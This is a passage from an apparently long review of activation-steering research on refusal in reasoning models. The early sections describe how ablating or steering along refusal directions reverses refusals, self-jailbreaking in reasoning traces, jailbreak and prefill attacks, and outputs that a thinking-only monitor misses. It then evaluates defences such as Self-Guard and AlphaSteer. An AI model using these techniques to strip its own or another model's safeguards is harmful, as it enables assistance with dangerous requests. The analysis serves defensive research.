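| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.888 | 0.294 | 38.7% | 0.4% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.713 | 0.819 | 29.8% | 3.9% | 4.1% |
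| Qwen3-8B | 0.498 | 0.604 | 60.0% | 7.5% | 8.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.519 | 0.562 | 93.4% | 3.5% | 7.0% |

The 24 prompts are those that all four models refused without any intervention. On these, ablating the thinking direction had three times the effect of ablating the prompt direction in DeepSeek's distilled Llama model, while ablating the prompt direction had a slightly larger effect in the other three. If the prompts count as 24 independent observations, each of those three differences is about one standard error or less, whereas the difference in the Llama model is nearly six. On the full test set, ablating the thinking direction left fewer refusals in every model, although the difference in the distilled Qwen model was only 0.2 percentage points. Overall, the two directions seem to have worked about equally well in three models, and the thinking direction seems to have worked much better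 in the Llama model.

Unfinished outputs score 0, which affects the GPT-OSS-20B results. On the 24 prompts, about 40% of this model's traces never finished after Yamaguchi and colleagues ablated the prompt direction, compared with 4% for the thinking direction. Among finished outputs, the mean score was roughly 0.94 for the prompt direction and 0.54 for the thinking direction. The prompt direction therefore had a much larger effect on refusal than the table suggests, but it also did much more damage.

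The two dissimilar vectors may have such similar effects because refusal depends on several directions and disrupting any of them is enough, as Wollschläger and colleagues' results in chat models would suggest. Alternatively, the prompt direction may have had its effect before thinking began. Yamaguchi and colleagues ablated it at the prompt tokens as well as in the trace, and Ri and colleagues found that the coming refusal is already readable at the first thinking token. Distinguishing these explanations would require ablating the prompt direction at thinking tokens only. An earlier version of the study came close to this. According to Yang and colleagues, steering or ablating a "caution" direction specifically while the model wrote its trace raised compliance. This shows that intervening in the trace can work, but not that a vector from the prompt would work there.

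The low cosine similarity is also hard to interpret, because the two directions differ in more than token position. The thinking direction comes from comparing individual traces instead of prompts, and a trace that ends in refusal usually contains sentences about ethics and declining. An average over all those tokens will partly reflect their wording. The two directions could therefore be dissimilar even if the model represented its decision the same way at both positions.

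### One vector and four treatments of the trace

Yang and colleagues studied only DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but they separated a vector's effect on the activations from its effect on the text. They computed a refusal direction at the last end-of-prompt token, using 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless ones. They tested on 100 other harmful requests that the model also refused. They then used the direction to steer the model away from refusal at one layer, across all token positions, and varied what happened to the thinking trace.

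| Trace that precedes the answer | Steering during the answer | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0% |
| Original, kept fixed | Yes | 39% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| Regenerated under steering | Yes | 94% |
| Regenerated under steering, then reused | None | 48% |

With the original trace kept fixed, the vector could change the activations at every thinking token but none of the words, and it reversed 39% of refusals. Yang and colleagues repeated this condition with a direction taken from the end-of-thinking token and reversed 43%. With 100 prompts, a four-point gap is well within chance, so in this test a vector from the end of the prompt did about as well as one from the end of the thinking. This is the closest either study comes to testing only whether a direction transfers between positions. The result is favourable, although neither vector was very effective while the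 text stayed the same.

Removing the trace raised compliance from 39% to 70%. The requests and the kind of vector were the same, so the difference measures how strongly the original trace kept the model refusing. Regenerating the trace under steering raised compliance to 94%, because the vector could then also influence the answer through the trace. The last row isolates the trace's effect. When the model answered without steering after a trace it had written under steering, it complied 48% of the time.

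All the rows except the one with no trace form a two-by-two design. The text alone reversed 48% of refusals, the vector alone 39%, and both together 94%. If the two had worked independently, together they would have reversed about 68%. The 94% is even slightly above the sum of the separate effects, 87%. Either the text and the vector mostly reverse different refusals, or each makes the other more effective. Yang and colleagues conclude that the activations and the trace jointly maintain refusal, and the results support that for this model.

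The 70% figure is the least reliable of these because Yang and colleagues did not report how often the model complies without a trace or steering. They had selected requests that the model refused after its original trace, so removing that trace could have raised compliance by itself. By contrast, refusals became more common when Yin and colleagues cut thinking short in models with a refusal cliff, including this one. The two results are compatible if a trace makes the answer more likely to match the trace's conclusion, since all of Yang and colleagues' traces had ended in refusal and many of Yin and colleagues' ended in harmful answers.

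The 39% may also come disproportionately from traces that argue only weakly for refusal. In both published examples where steering reversed a refusal despite a fixed trace, the trace spends most of its length working through the request and raises objections fairly late. These are only two examples, but they suggest that steering would reverse fewer refusals than the average implies when the trace argues firmly for refusing. One of the two answers, which the study presents as compliant, ends by recommending that the user learn about defence instead. Yang and colleagues also checked the safety classifier that judged the answers by hand and found that it mislabelled 12% of the answers that were not refusals and slightly more of those that were. Errors of that size cannot explain a gap between 39% and 94%, but they matter for smaller gaps.

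The reported rates also appear to be the highest from a sweep over layers, which somewhat inflates the results for every steered condition. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Yamaguchi and colleagues report a random-vector control, so it is unclear how much of the effect any large enough disturbance would have produced.

### The model that both studies used

The two studies seem to disagree about DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Ablating the prompt direction gave a mean score of only 0.294 in Yamaguchi and colleagues' test, but steering along a prompt direction reversed 94% of refusals in the test by Yang and colleagues.

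Much of the gap comes from the choice of prompts. The first test used 24 prompts that even the most compliant of four models refused. On the 487 prompts, ablating the prompt direction cut this model's refusal rate by about three quarters, from 38.7% to 10.1%.

The type of intervention probably explains some of the remaining difference. Ablation reduces an activation's component along the direction to zero, whereas steering with a fixed vector can push it past zero. A direction that contributes only modestly to refusal during thinking would therefore have little effect when ablated, but could still have a large effect when used for steering. Since a defender adds a vector, Yang and colleagues' experiment is the better guide to what a prompt direction can do in this model, and the low score under ablation is a weak reason to reject the direction.

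### From a chat model to its reasoning sibling

Both studies took their directions from the reasoning model itself, so neither tested weight transfer. Yong and Bach (2025) tested it in *Self-Jailbreaking*, while investigating why reasoning training makes models less safe. They noticed that a model fine-tuned on mathematics or code often produces reasoning that justifies answering a harmful request, for instance by assuming, with no basis in the prompt, that the user is a security professional. On 313 harmful prompts, attack success rates were below 5% for the original chat models and 60% to 95% for the reasoning models derived from them. Yet the reasoning models answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time when asked whether the same prompts were safe.

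Yong and Bach studied s1.1-7B using two directions extracted from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the chat model it came from. They used the chat model because it followed system prompts better. They gave it 100 safety-related questions under pairs of opposite system prompts, such as one that told it to comply and one that told it to refuse. They took the difference between its mean activations over the two sets of responses as the compliance direction. They extracted a perceived-harmfulness direction using system prompts that controlled whether the model judged a question safe or unsafe.

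They then took 102 traces in which annotators had marked the sentences where s1.1-7B reasoned its way into complying. Adding the perceived-harmfulness vector at every layer right after such a sentence brought refusals back. So a vector from a chat model also made a reasoning model refuse when added partway through its thinking.

The vector worked even though the experiment changed both the weights and the kind of token. But s1.1-7B is an easy case because it was fine-tuned from its parent on only 1,000 examples, whereas DeepSeek fine-tuned its distilled models on about 800,000. The vector also came from response tokens, not the end of the prompt, and it represents harmfulness, not refusal. Finally, Yong and Bach knew from the annotations exactly when to intervene, while a deployed defence would need a way to detect this.

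Steering vectors do not always transfer equally well, even between closely related models that don't reason. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) transferred refusal directions between successive versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Adding the base model's direction to the supervised fine-tuned version made it refuse 85% of inputs, a higher rate than the same direction produced in the base model. The direction worked less well in the final instruct version, which had also had preference training. A defender who reuses a vector in another model would therefore have to choose the steering strength again.

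Further evidence on what reasoning training does to such a direction comes from Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*. They computed a safety direction in two Qwen2.5 chat models, fine-tuned the models on 10,000 harmless reasoning examples, and measured how far the activations on harmful prompts had moved along it:

d = (h after fine-tuning − h before) · ŝ

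Here ŝ is the safety direction scaled to length 1, and a negative d means a shift away from refusal. In the 7B model, d was negative at every one of the layers identified as most relevant to safety, with a mean of −7.08. In the 3B model, it was positive at some layers, negative at others, and averaged almost exactly zero. The share of harmful requests that the models fulfilled rose from 10% to 20% in the 3B model and from 13% to 25% in the 7B model. Fine-tuned 14B, Gemma and Ministral models did not show this combination of weaker safety and preserved reasoning.

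If the shift is uniform, a defender could correct for it by adding back about 7 units of the old direction. Zhu and colleagues did not try this, and their probe results suggest it might not be enough. After fine-tuning, one probe could still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones with 98% accuracy, but a second probe could no longer predict refusal any better than always guessing the more common outcome. They conclude that the models recognise harm but no longer act on it. This conclusion is too strong, because the models still declined to fulfil roughly 75% to 80% of the harmful requests. The models had also just learned to write long reasoning traces, so the decision to refuse may now form during thinking, after the point the probe measured.

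No published study seems to have taken a refusal vector from a model's thinking mode and applied it in the same model's non-thinking mode, or the reverse. Qwen3 would suit this test because it has both modes in the same weights. In the closest experiment, Yang and colleagues found that a vector from the end of the prompt reversed most refusals whether or not the model wrote a thinking trace. But they created the no-trace condition by removing the trace from a model that normally writes one, rather than using a non-thinking mode that its developers had trained.

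### A direction for skipping the thinking

A vector found at the prompt can also affect refusal by changing whether the model thinks. *Steering the CensorShip* (Cyberey and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek's distilled models sometimes close the thinking trace immediately and go straight to the answer, mostly on topics that are politically sensitive in China. The distilled Qwen 7B model skipped its thinking on 75% of 1,455 such prompts, compared with 5% of harmful prompts and 2% of harmless ones.

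After the start-of-thinking marker, the model produces a double line break if it will skip the thinking trace and a single one if it will think. Cyberey and Evans scored each prompt by the difference between the probabilities of these two tokens, and used the scores as weights when averaging activations at the last prompt token. Adding multiples of the resulting vector smoothly raised or lowered the probability of skipping the trace. In their examples, restoring the thinking also led the model to discuss topics that it had previously declined or answered with official positions.

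They call this thought suppression and treat it as a second form of censorship, alongside ordinary refusal. They tested their separate refusal vector only on chat models, so they did not measure how the two directions relate inside one reasoning model. The behaviour suggests that the two can overlap. The 7B model's trace was empty in 97% of its refusals on the sensitive prompts, compared with only 19% of its refusals on ordinary harmful prompts.

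If a model skips its thinking on political prompts, and many of the refused prompts used to extract a refusal direction are political, the difference in means will include whatever makes the model skip its thinking. Adding the vector may then produce quick refusals by suppressing the trace. Counting empty traces would reveal this effect, which an attack success rate does not measure.

Yang and colleagues suggest suppressing the reasoning trace as a defence whenever the activations already contain a refusal signal. But in their own experiments, removing a trace that had ended in refusal made a model steered towards compliance comply more often. Suppression should help when the trace would have led the model to abandon a refusal, as in Yong and Bach's examples, and hurt when the trace would have supported the refusal. The defence would therefore require predicting which effect the trace would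 have from a signal read at the end of the prompt.

### Whether the results should hold when strengthening refusal

In chat models, a vector that weakens refusal in one direction usually strengthens it in the other. Cyberey and Evans steered eight chat models both ways with matched strengths. Steering away from refusal reduced the average probability of refusing harmful requests to 28% or less in every model, on each of three test sets. Steering towards refusal raised the average probability of refusing ordinary harmless instructions to at least 93% in six models, but only to 69% in Yi-1.5-6B and 47% in Llama-2-7B. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also reports increases in refusal, and controls with random vectors confirmed that the increases depended on the direction. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) provides some evidence from a reasoning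 model, reporting that adding a direction from near the end of the prompt made Qwen3-14B refuse nearly all harmless instructions.

In *Question, Then Affirm*, Xu, Wang and Zhu (2026) tried to restore refusal on 13 prompts that Qwen3.5-VL-27B refused in their original wording but accepted when reworded with the same meaning. For each prompt, they calculated the difference between the two versions' activations at one layer, over the last 21 prompt positions, and added it while the model processed the reworded version. The model then refused 12 of the 13 reworded prompts. Adding the full difference replaces the activations with those from the version the model refused, which makes this result less impressive.

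Their second experiment is a better test. They averaged the 13 differences into one fixed vector and applied it to 15 new cases. It restored refusal in 11 of them, while random vectors of the same size restored it in at most 2. It also caused 2 new refusals among 26 harmless prompts, but they had picked those prompts based on the model's earlier behavior on them, so the over-refusal rate is only a rough indication. They mention neither a thinking trace nor a thinking mode. The experiment shows that a vector added only at the prompt can restore refusal fairly selectively in a recent model, but it is not evidence about a model that thinks between the prompt and the answer.

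If the mechanism is symmetric, Yang and colleagues' results suggest that adding a protective vector from the start of thinking should make the model write a more cautious trace, which should preserve part of the effect even if the operator then stops steering. Adding the vector only after the model has reasoned its way towards a harmful answer should do much less, because the existing text would counteract it, as the original traces did in the 39% condition. But Yong and Bach's result shows that steering can overcome text that leans towards compliance, at least in s1.1-7B with a harmfulness vector.

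There are also reasons to expect strengthening refusal to differ from weakening it. Ablation has no protective counterpart, because removing a component is well defined, while restoring it requires someone to choose how much. Yamaguchi and colleagues' comparison of the two directions is therefore a weaker guide for defenders than Yang and colleagues' steering. But Yang and colleagues began with requests that the model refused, while a defender cares about the ones it answers, some of which it may never refuse on its own. In the defender's favour, a refusal should be easier to produce than a detailed answer, since it takes only a few words and no expertise.

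A direction found at the prompt can probably push a reasoning model towards refusal while it thinks. Whether it can do so without also making the model refuse harmless prompts is much less certain. Experiments that weaken refusal provide almost no evidence on this, because a harmless prompt that the model still answers is unaffected. Adding a refusal vector throughout the thinking, however, pushes the model equally towards refusal on every harmless prompt, and the feedback that turns a small push into a firm refusal can work on those prompts too.

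## Defence trials that steer every prompt

A defender who steers every prompt doesn't have to decide which ones are dangerous, but the steering must not ruin the answers to harmless prompts. Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Self-Guard* on Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters in thinking mode. They combined a fixed steering vector with a written safety instruction. They also tested AlphaSteer, a defence for chat models.

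### How Self-Guard works

Self-Guard first adds a system message instructing the model to be a responsible AI and avoid harmful or misleading content, then a similar reminder after the user's request. This text on its own is an older defence called Self-Reminder, so the trial has a natural control condition.

To obtain the vector, Zheng and colleagues took 1,000 harmful requests from a safety training set called STAR-1 and ran each through the model with and without the safety text. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt and subtracted the averages:

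v = (mean of h with the safety text) − (mean of h without it)

When the model is in use, every prompt gets the safety text, and the operator adds the vector to the resulting state h′:

h″ = h′ + αv

At the last prompt token, the text has already shifted the average harmful request by v, so adding αv there enlarges that shift. With α = 0.5, the average request's total shift is 1.5 times what the text alone produces.

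This vector captures whatever the safety text changes. Much of that may be caution, but some could reflect a longer prompt that ends with an instruction. The vector is not a refusal direction in the usual sense, because it was built without harmless requests or a comparison of refused and answered requests. Zheng and colleagues did not compare it with a refusal or harmfulness direction.

The researchers steered layer 20 with α = 0.5 in Qwen3-8B, and layers 30, 31 and 32 with α = 0.3 in the 4B and 14B models. The three additions can build up because the residual stream carries each one forward. If the vectors at neighbouring layers point roughly the same way, the total push by layer 32 is closer to 0.9 than to 0.3. Layer 32 is very late in the 36-layer 4B model, so the vector can affect little besides the choice of the next token.

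Zheng and colleagues chose these settings by trying different layers and strengths on 200 harmful requests. They do not mention using harmless prompts or reasoning problems to choose them, so their later results on those kinds of prompts are a fairer test.

It is unclear whether Self-Guard steers the thinking itself. Zheng and colleagues list the layers and strengths in their appendix, but they never give the token positions. Their formula adds the vector to the state of the input, which taken literally means the prompt alone. However, they also write that the vector guides the model's reasoning during inference, and many steering implementations add a vector at every token of both prompt and output. If Self-Guard does this too, the trial is evidence that a reasoning model can tolerate a small push at every thinking token; otherwise, it is evidence about steering the prompt and letting the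 effect carry over into the trace.

### What the vector adds to the safety text

The table compares no defence, the safety text alone, and the safety text plus the vector. The SORRY-Bench column shows the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled, and the other percentages are attack success rates. WildJailbreak contains jailbreak prompts, and FORTRESS contains expert-written requests about national security and public safety.

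| Model | Defence | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | WildJailbreak | FORTRESS | XS-Test F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 40.8% | 53.2% | 44.3% | 52.0% | 0.861 |
| | Text | 12.0% | 27.2% | 16.9% | 24.4% | 0.925 |
| | Text and vector | 4.8% | 18.9% | 12.9% | 17.4% | 0.893 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 35.5% | 53.9% | 40.3% | 52.2% | 0.831 |
| | Text | 10.5% | 22.7% | 10.4% | 19.2% | 0.926 |
| | Text and vector | 5.0% | 16.6% | 8.0% | 16.0% | 0.920 |
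| Qwen3-14B | None | 38.0% | 45.9% | 33.1% | 47.2% | 0.871 |
| | Text | 6.8% | 18.2% | 6.3% | 14.4% | 0.931 |
| | Text and vector | 3.0% | 13.0% | 4.8% | 11.2% | 0.910 |

Most of the improvement came from the text, which on HarmBench accounted for 80% of the total in the 4B model, 82% in the 8B model and 89% in the 14B model. The vector then removed more than half of the remaining harmful answers on HarmBench, which in the 4B model meant 29 prompts out of 400. On the other three benchmarks, it removed less than a third of what remained.

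The vector adds a modest benefit, but the experiment's design leaves the size of that benefit uncertain. Zheng and colleagues did not test the vector without the text. Its effect alone might be much larger, because there would be more harmful answers to prevent, or much smaller, if it only works after the text has made the model more cautious. They also did not try a random vector of the same length or a more strongly worded instruction. ReasoningGuard, a text-only defence, did about as well as Self-Guard on the 14B model.

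Self-Guard compares more favourably with a model fine-tuned on STAR-1, the same data used to build its vector. Without changing any weights, it beat the fine-tuned model on WildJailbreak and FORTRESS at all three sizes, though fine-tuning did better on HarmBench, with attack success rates between 0.5% and 1.5%.

Any increase in wrongful refusals is harder to read from the table, because Zheng and colleagues report an F1 score for XS-Test instead of an over-refusal rate. XS-Test contains 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous and 200 harmful ones. F1 can rise when a model refuses more of the harmful prompts, even if it also refuses more of the harmless ones. Suppose a model refuses 160 of the harmful prompts and 10 of the harmless ones. With refusal as the class to detect, its F1 is 0.865. If the safety text raises those counts to 190 and 20, F1 rises to 0.927 even though the over-refusal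 rate doubles from 4% to 8%. The counts are invented, but the scores are close to Qwen3-4B's actual ones.

The drop in F1 from 0.925 to 0.893 after adding the vector is easier to interpret, because a vector that pushes towards refusal should rarely make the model answer a harmful prompt it would otherwise have refused. If it never does, only new refusals of harmless prompts can lower F1. Under the same definition, a drop this large takes at least 13 of them, about 5% of the harmless prompts. F1 fell by 0.021 for the 14B model and by only 0.006 for the 8B model. The 8B model is also the one that Zheng and colleagues steered at a single middle layer, though with three models this may be a coincidence.

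The vector did not detectably reduce accuracy on reasoning problems. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems, accuracy with the vector was 90.6%, 90.2% and 92.8% in order of model size, compared with 89.8%, 91.0% and 94.2% with the text alone. On AIME 2024, a much harder contest with 30 problems, the 4B and 14B models each solved one fewer problem with the vector, and the 8B model solved the same number. Changes on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and MMLU-Pro (broad academic knowledge) were also small enough to be due to chance. Zheng and colleagues say they averaged three runs, but every AIME score is a whole number of thirtieths, as a single run would give. Either way, 30 problems are too few to rule out a loss of several percentage points.

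### The gap between noticing a risk and refusing

Zheng and colleagues explain their results by an "awareness-compliance gap", in which a reasoning model often notices that a request is harmful but complies anyway. They attribute the gap to sycophancy, a tendency to please the user. In their account, the safety text makes the model notice the risk, and the vector makes it act on what it noticed.

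The main example is a request for a blog post promoting an essential oil as a treatment for depression and schizophrenia. With the text alone, Qwen3 mentions in its trace the need to avoid misleading information, looks for a compromise, and then writes an enthusiastic post. With the vector added, it concludes in its trace that it should not endorse the product, and it declines the request.

To measure the gap, they counted a model as aware of a risk if its trace contained any of 19 words and phrases, such as "illegal", "harmful" and "misleading". They measured compliance with safety rules as one minus the attack success rate. The safety text produced near-perfect awareness by this count, but compliance was lower.

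The awareness count is weak evidence because the safety text contains two of the keywords, "harmful" and "misleading". A reasoning model often begins by restating its instructions, so it can be counted as aware before it has considered the request. In the blog post example, the sentence "I need to be responsible and not spread harmful or misleading info" would be enough. The list also contains "false", "incorrect" and "sensitive", which appear in reasoning about many harmless topics. Two annotators checked the keywords and agreed closely, but their agreement does not measure how often a keyword reflects a judgement about the request.

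Once awareness is close to 100%, the gap also nearly equals the attack success rate. On HarmBench, the 14B model's gap would shrink from about 6.8 to 3.0 percentage points, which is the improvement already in the table.

In a second analysis, Zheng and colleagues measured the probability that the token immediately after each awareness word belonged to a list of refusal words. The vector raised this probability for every model and benchmark. But the list includes "so", "therefore", "thus", "hence" and "consequently". After writing "this could be harmful, so", a model may decline, or it may continue with "I'll keep the details general". A higher probability of "so" shows that the vector changes what the model writes after awareness words, but shows little about whether the model refuses.

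Other evidence for the gap is much stronger. In Yong and Bach's study, reasoning models mostly answered requests that they called unsafe when asked to judge them. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* describes traces in which a model recognises harmful intent early and overrides that judgement in later steps. Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, found a related pattern in models with thinking switched off, using prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer. As the forced opening grew longer, the refusal signal in the activations fell to the level seen with harmless prompts, while the harmfulness signal stayed above that level.

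The gap very likely exists, but Self-Guard's keywords do not establish its size, and none of Zheng and colleagues' experiments tests whether sycophancy causes it. A better measure would have a judge decide whether each trace concludes that the request is harmful, including traces written without the safety text. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) graded traces in roughly this way in *Chain of Risk*, but for harmful content instead of awareness of harm. They had two language models score each trace against written criteria and compared a sample of the scores with those of three people.

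### How AlphaSteer tries to spare harmless prompts

Self-Guard adds the same vector to a recipe request and a bomb request. Sheng and colleagues designed AlphaSteer so that the vector depends on the activation:

h′ = h + αWh

Here W is a square matrix that the operator fits once, in advance. Ideally Wh is zero when h comes from a harmless prompt and equals the refusal direction r when h comes from a harmful one.

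A null-space constraint handles the harmless prompts. Let H₀ be a matrix whose columns are the activations of many harmless prompts. Hardly any of these prompts have a component along certain directions in activation space. Let P be the projection onto those directions, so that PH₀ ≈ 0. If W = MP for some matrix M, then WH₀ = MPH₀ ≈ 0, so the operator can choose M freely without affecting the harmless prompts in the sample.

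The harmful half is a regression. Let H₁ hold the activations of harmful prompts and let R be a matrix in which every column is r. AlphaSteer chooses M to minimise

‖MPH₁ − R‖² + c‖MP‖²

The first term asks for a push of r on every harmful prompt. The second keeps the matrix small so that it does not react violently to slight differences between activations, with c setting how much that matters. Writing X = PH₁, the solution is

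W = RXᵀ(XXᵀ + cI)⁻¹

As a two-dimensional example, suppose harmless prompts have activations such as (2, 0) and (5, 0), and harmful ones have (1, 2) and (3, 2). The second coordinate is always zero for harmless prompts, so P keeps that coordinate and discards the first. If r = (3, 4) and we ignore the penalty, the fitted map is W(x, y) = (y/2) · r. This adds nothing to the harmless activations and adds r to the harmful ones. A jailbreak at (4, 1) gets only half of r because its second coordinate is half that of the harmful prompts.

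AlphaSteer has no threshold that switches the steering on or off, so it acts on every prompt and relies on the matrix to make most of the pushes negligible. Li and colleagues' method, by contrast, steers along a direction only when the activation is closer to the average unsafe example than to the average safe one.

Sheng and colleagues report that AlphaSteer greatly improved chat models' safety across several jailbreak attacks without reducing their general abilities. Another team's paper, *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), introduces a competing method and reports that AlphaSteer gave a worse trade-off between the effect of steering and accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, in all three models tested. AlphaSteer's losses were largest on Qwen 2.5 7B.

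### AlphaSteer on reasoning models

Zheng and colleagues ran AlphaSteer on the same Qwen3 models as Self-Guard. Each cell shows the result without a defence, then with AlphaSteer.

| Model | HarmBench attack success | FORTRESS attack success | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40.8% → 39.5% | 52.0% → 45.2% | 73.3% → 20.0% | 89.6% → 73.4% | 54.5% → 30.8% | 65.8% → 60.8% |
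| Qwen3-8B | 35.5% → 36.3% | 52.2% → 56.9% | 73.3% → 23.3% | 92.2% → 65.8% | 53.0% → 27.2% | 72.2% → 63.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.0% → 30.8% | 47.2% → 41.4% | 80.0% → 23.3% | 92.8% → 73.4% | 56.6% → 37.9% | 75.6% → 71.2% |

AlphaSteer did close to the reverse of what it should do. It barely protected the 4B model, left the 8B model slightly worse on both safety benchmarks in the table, and helped the 14B model somewhat. The clearest gain was against PAIR, an attack that rewrites a request until it works. PAIR's success rate against the 14B model fell from 37% to 15%. Yet AlphaSteer badly damaged reasoning on harmless problems, where the push should have been close to zero. The 8B model's score on GPQA Diamond, a four-option multiple-choice test, fell almost to the 25% expected from guessing.

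Over-refusal is an unlikely explanation. XS-Test F1 rose very slightly in all three models, and a model that still answers alarming-sounding questions about harmless topics has no obvious reason to refuse algebra problems. The models more likely made mistakes in their working or didn't reach an answer within the 32,768-token limit.

### Why the reasoning may have collapsed

Zheng and colleagues did not investigate the cause, so what follows is inference.

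Token position is the most obvious possible cause. AlphaSteer fits W to activations at the last token of the prompt, and the null-space constraint covers only activations that resemble those. A token in the middle of a proof may have large components along directions where the last tokens of harmless prompts have none. In the two-dimensional example, a harmless thinking token at (2, 1.5) would get three quarters of the full refusal push. If the operator applies W throughout the trace, such errors can recur at thousands of tokens.

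The losses fit this explanation reasonably well. AIME problems usually need the longest working, and AlphaSteer lowered the models' scores there by 50 to 57 percentage points, compared with 4 to 9 on MMLU-Pro. But a model weakened in some other way would also tend to lose more on harder problems, so the losses do not show that position is the cause.

An experiment with a different vector indirectly supports the view that the position of the steering is to blame. *TrustMI* (2026) describes steering Qwen3.5-9B to trust its user less while leaving the thinking trace unsteered. On harmless agent tasks, the strongest protective setting lowered the score by 14.6 points with thinking off and 5.0 points with thinking on. An unsteered trace apparently gives a model a chance to recover from steering elsewhere, though the thinking runs also had four times the output limit, which may have helped.

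The main alternative explanation is poor settings. Zheng and colleagues tuned Self-Guard's layers and strengths for each model, but do not report the layers, strengths or training prompts they used for AlphaSteer. A strength that suited an older chat model could be far too high for Qwen3. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* also reports weak results on Qwen 2.5 7B, so AlphaSteer may work poorly on Qwen models whether or not they think.

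Steering too strongly would explain the damage to reasoning but not the poor protection. Perhaps the push on harmful prompts was large but the model reasoned its way back to an answer in its trace, much as a fixed trace counteracted most of the steering in Yang, Meier and colleagues' experiments. Or perhaps the harmful prompts in these benchmarks have little component along the directions W can use, in which case raising α would harm reasoning further without making the model much safer.

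Zheng and colleagues were also testing a competitor to their own method, and people rarely tune a baseline as carefully as their own work. That concern is smaller than usual here because four of them (Liang, Wang, Zhang and Chua) also co-wrote AlphaSteer, so the team included people who knew the method well and had no obvious wish to make it look bad. I would still not conclude that null-space steering fails on reasoning models in general.

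The missing experiment is to run AlphaSteer on Qwen3-8B at one fixed strength, first applying W to the prompt alone and then to every token. If the reasoning collapses only when W is applied to every token, the cause is where W is applied, and the obvious fix would be to refit W with harmless thinking tokens among the columns of H₀. If the reasoning collapses in both cases, the thinking trace is probably not the problem.

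## Defence trials that steer only when a danger signal appears

A gate is a simpler way than AlphaSteer's matrix to leave harmless prompts unaffected. If the danger score computed from the activations stays below a threshold, the gate applies no steering, and the model answers exactly as it would without a defence.

Steering only when a danger signal appears began with chat models. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with three earlier ones. CAST tests the prompt's activations against a threshold and adds a refusal vector if they cross it. AdaSteer varies the steering strength using a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. SafeSwitch uses a trained probe to decide when to switch on refusal. The earlier methods only had to handle a prompt and an answer, but a reasoning model's thinking may also contain harmful material.

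### Leaks and escapes

Li and colleagues measured how often a model's thinking and its answer differ in safety. Two judge models scored both texts from 1 to 5 under each of twenty safety principles, such as physical harm, privacy and misinformation. A text counted as unsafe if its worst score, averaged over the two judges, was at least 4. Each response then falls into one of four groups:

| | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
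|---|---|---|
| Safe thinking | Safe | Escape |
| Unsafe thinking | Leak | Unsafe |

In one leak, a user asked GLM-Z1-9B how to cook poison into food to kill someone. In its trace, the model considered dosage and how to avoid detection, then it refused and suggested calling a crisis hotline. In one escape, a user asked the same model for recipes that could exist in the video game Half-Life 2. The model discussed the game's setting and sorted the recipes into categories in its trace, then gave instructions for real weapons in its answer.

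Both failures were rare on the 41,000 prompts that Li and colleagues ran through each of 15 models. Leaks ranged from 0.02% of responses in GPT-OSS-20B to 3.05% in DeepMath-Zero-7B, and escapes from 0.03% to 1.69%. Escapes outnumbered leaks in six models. How much a leak matters depends on who can see the trace. A company that hides its model's thinking may tolerate leaks unless it stores the traces or passes them to other software. An escape endangers the user's potential victims whether or not the trace is hidden, and a monitor that checks only the thinking will miss it.

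### One direction for each safety principle

Li and colleagues' defence, adaptive multi-principle steering, reuses the twenty principles. For each principle k, they collected prompts that had led the model to an unsafe response. They then asked the model to try again, showing it the judge's explanation of what was wrong, and kept the new responses that scored 1. The average activation over the first set is the unsafe centroid uₖ, and the average over the second is the safe centroid sₖ. The steering direction has length 1 and points from unsafe to safe:

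vₖ = (sₖ − uₖ) / ‖sₖ − uₖ‖

When a new prompt arrives with activation h, the gate compares its distances to the two centroids:

gₖ = ‖h − sₖ‖ − ‖h − uₖ‖

A positive gₖ means that h is closer to the unsafe centroid. The operator adds up the directions of all principles whose gₖ exceeds a margin δ:

h′ = h + α × (sum of vₖ over all k with gₖ > δ)

In an example with one principle and δ = 0, the safe centroid is at (0, 0) and the unsafe centroid is at (4, 0), so the direction is v = (−1, 0). A prompt with activation (3, 1) is √10 ≈ 3.16 from the safe centroid and √2 ≈ 1.41 from the unsafe one, so g = 1.75 and the gate opens. With α = 2, the push moves the activation to (1, 1). The distances are now 1.41 and 3.16, so g = −1.75 and the gate would be closed on a second check.

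With δ = 0, the value Li and colleagues used, the gate opens for any activation past the halfway point between the centroids (here, a first coordinate above 2), however far it is from both. A maths problem at (2.5, 30) resembles neither group, but its g is 0.07, so it gets the same push as the dangerous prompt. With a margin of 0.1, it would not have been steered.

Twenty gates also give each harmless prompt twenty chances to trigger a false alarm. If each gate wrongly opened on 5% of harmless prompts, independently of the others, 64% of harmless prompts would get at least one push. The false alarms of real gates overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a false-alarm rate that is acceptable for one gate may still be too high for twenty.

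The way Li and colleagues built the centroids is another reason to expect false alarms. They took the activations for both centroids from prompt tokens, and the paired prompts differed mainly in the judge's explanation added to one of them. The direction may therefore partly represent the presence of a safety warning, as Self-Guard's vector does. Ordinary harmless prompts also lack such a warning, so they could fall on the unsafe side.

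It is also unclear which prompt tokens the gate uses. Li and colleagues say the first eight in their text but the last eight in their algorithm. Activations at the first eight tokens cannot reflect anything later in the prompt, so a gate based on them would often have to classify a request before the harmful part appears.

### What the steering changed

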